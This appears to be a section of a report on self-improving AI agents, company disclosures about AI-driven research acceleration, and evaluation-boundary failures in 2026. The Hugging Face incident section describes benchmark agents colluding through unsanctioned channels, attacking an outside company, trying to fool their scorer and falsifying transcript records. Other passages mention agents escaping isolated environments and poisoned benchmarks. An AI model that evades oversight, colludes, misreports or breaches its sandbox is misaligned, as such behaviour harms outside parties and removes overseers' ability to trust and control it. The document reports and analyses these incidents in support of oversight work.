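The three autonomous runs show how far automatic checks can replace that person. In the first, the auditing agent rejected the task because it gave the record as 215, when a result of 223 had already been published. Without the audit, the system would probably have reported a known result as a discovery. In the second, the reversed scorer passed every check. The third went much as intended, although limits on literature searches meant the agents could check the record against only one published table. These agents were writing scorers for new mathematical problems, and nothing rewarded them for making the scorers lenient.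 An agent writing tests for its own descendants would have more incentive to make them lenient, so these results are probably a best case.

The hyperagents paper cites two works that bear on the wider dispute. Sheth and co-authors state their position in the title of a 2025 paper, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-improvement for Safer Co-superintelligence*, favour people and AI improving together. Foerster also helped develop the hyperagents, so the dispute is not simply between two opposing camps. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that safety should not be framed only as a matter of absolute guarantees. They say a central challenge is to balance the benefits of such systems against how much people are willing to trust them without continuous checking.

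That argument is reasonable for properties that nobody can guarantee, such as the validity of a score. It is a weaker reason to relax limits that an outer program can enforce completely and with little overhead. The tasks can evolve without agents having access to the scoring code, the spending caps or the network settings.

People might keep control of the evaluator long after they have stopped reading every edit to the agents, because evaluators need to change much less often than agents do. Ganesan's four rewrites of the planet scorer came over four sessions, and one person could review each of them. Human review is slow, and requiring it for every edit to the agents would hold everything up if they changed faster than anybody could audit them. Keeping control of the evaluator would also become harder if agents proposed new tasks by the thousand.

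A developer could also keep one set of tasks fixed and add new tasks beside it. The fixed set would show drift from the original agent, and the new tasks would cover new abilities. Whenever the new tasks changed, the developer would have to rescore the old agents on them before comparing old agents with new ones. For an archive of 80 agents and 60 new tasks, that is 4,800 task attempts per revision. The developer could reduce this number by rescoring only the agents still likely to become parents.

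## What AI companies report about their own research and incidents

AI companies provide only indirect evidence about self-modifying agents, because their models help build successors under human supervision. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND. Company reports therefore can't establish how self-modification affects safety. They provide better evidence of how much of the companies' research AI already does and how well evaluation boundaries contain the most capable agents.

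### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a popular misreading of this figure as a share of engineers rather than code. The figure also doesn't measure how important the code is or who decided to write it.

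Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used economic models to estimate what this means for research. If each line of code is as useful as before, all his models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

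The assumption about how useful the code is matters a lot. If research output grows with the square root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much code brings 2.8 times the output, but only twice the output if the new code is half as useful per line.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Reviewers may check less carefully to keep up. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao of Tufts University warns that engineers could become "rubber stamps".

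A report Anthropic published on 17 September comes closer to measuring research. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

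Anthropic's models made these ratings, so the evaluator is not fully independent of what it measures. However, a constant bias towards Claude would not explain the increase. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with leading one in ten of the tasks that people led, February's figure would have been about 10% or more. Bias could explain much of the increase only if something changed between February and August, such as the rating model or how easily Claude's work could be mistaken for leadership. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a sample of the tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

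OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research, because AI could do a large share of the research without speeding it up much, for example if people spent the time they saved on checking its work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

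In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

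METR published its own estimate in November, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

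The table compares METR's estimates with what employees reported about themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises most of METR's estimates.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the pace | About 2 times the earlier pace, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
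| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Employees' own estimates of their productivity | About 12 times what it would be without AI |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews with employees who use Anthropic's most capable internal model. It is not directly comparable with the others, because a person can get much more done without the company's models improving at the same rate. Employees may also overestimate the benefit. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a survey of employees provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

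METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. AI's share affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is short of doubling.

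Anthropic then announced that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of the company's documents. On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

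Using a forecast here seems sensible, because a threshold that triggers new safeguards is more useful if the company acts before the dangerous model exists. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement.

METR, an outside evaluator with access to private data, had also reviewed the August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration.

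### What outsiders cannot check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

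His second reason is a real safety concern. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what people believed about its research. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot repeat the analysis.

Other companies have disclosed less. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much research companies have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. The last would be especially valuable because a company might report the same share of AI-written code whether its AI implements people's ideas or generates the ideas itself, which is much closer to a system that improves itself.

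Sarma and colleagues also describe a current security risk, which is that research agents already have a trusted employee's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. Roesner and Kohno's poisoned benchmarks are a small example of how this might work, since the insecure habit survived later rounds of self-modification on clean tasks. A company that trains a new model may use code, training data or tests that the old agent wrote, even though it does not copy the old agent's instructions.

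### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known failure of an evaluation boundary in 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, none of which were rewriting themselves, and intended to keep each one isolated from the others.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

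Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that benchmark errors made impossible. They soon found a shortcut to the expected answers, but believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail them for using it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents still put a lot of effort into trying to fool it, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

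The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false results, though all of these appeared to be small trials. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records afterwards. Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach apparently helped, but did not ensure that everything in it was true.

The investigation had limits. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report. The researchers acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

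The investigation was also incomplete. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If those exchanges helped agents earn higher rewards, training may have strengthened the habit. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into this kind of cause.

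Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. In September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment the company had meant to isolate.

### When the boundary itself fails

A sandbox or a hidden test provides a guarantee only while its boundary holds. In these cases, companies with large security budgets wrongly believed that their agents were isolated. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the boundary holds, such as results from testers who regularly try to break it.

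A boundary that held in a small experiment may also fail in a larger one simply because there are more agents, even if they are no more capable. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular gap. Ten agents would almost certainly miss it, but with 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, the one that finds it can tell the others.

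Errors in the evaluator add to the pressure to cheat. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, so removing impossible tasks is a safety measure as well as a way to get more accurate scores. Some incentive would remain, because cheating can be easier than solving a difficult but possible task.

In a self-modification loop, selection could also have passed successful cheating on to later agents, as with the leaked Polyglot solutions. This did not happen at OpenAI, but the incident weakens the assumption that agents will leave the evaluator alone because it is outside the code they can edit.

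### How the companies responded

After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the model weights and delayed related training runs. The September incident led it to pause reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on its most advanced models while it strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that developers in safety-critical industries have traditionally used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy. A safety case for continuing a training run has the same difficulty as one for a self-modifying agent, because the resulting model does not exist yet. It could still cover the sandbox, the monitoring and the conditions for stopping the run, which the company can inspect in advance.

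In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with continuing access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, these evaluators could examine training as well as finished models, investigate incidents and publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Anthropic committed to this arrangement, and in October it agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices.

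Embedded evaluators could find problems that tests of a finished model would miss. How much the public learns will depend on those restrictions. The eleven-week study of Anthropic's pace was a separate project, but it shows that a company can give unusually wide access and still withhold most of the key evidence from everyone else.

On 30 November, Anthropic committed not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities until 14 days after training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

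The wait gives evaluators a fixed model to test before that model helps build another, much like freezing an agent before deployment. But two weeks is short compared with the eleven METR needed for its study of Anthropic's pace, although testing one model is a narrower job. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the wait, so their work continues.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. His objection seems right if the purpose is to prevent a runaway loop. But Amodei presents the wait more as a way to establish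 the practice before it is urgently needed. Even 14 days has some value for that purpose, and Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait.

### A runaway loop or ordinary tools?

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what they mean. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations. Some observers see the start of the "intelligence explosion" that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, in which machines design ever better machines, while others see people using better tools.

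John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a more ordinary view in the Los Angeles Times. He points out that researchers have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models improve AI systems by themselves have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. The METR study supports part of this view. Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports the study's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

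Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. He argues that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

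The main question is whether AI speeds up model development once or keeps speeding it up. Suppose a new generation of models used to take six months. If AI halves that time once, ten generations take 30 months, and so do the next ten. If each generation instead takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten take about 27 months and the next ten take less than three.

A single estimate that progress has doubled is not enough to distinguish between these cases. METR found no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which favours Aguirre's view, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the details. Progress levelled off in small self-modification experiments, but this does not show which case is right either, because those agents used frozen models and companies keep training new ones.

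The companies' own forecasts suggest that full recursive self-improvement could come soon. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that models might be able to build their successors without human intervention in the near future. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it still sees value in pursuing it because an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. Both companies have commercial reasons to present their models as powerful, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than repeated measurements would be. The most useful measurements would track how much AI speeds up research over several generations of models, and people outside the company would be able to check how much of the gain came from AI.
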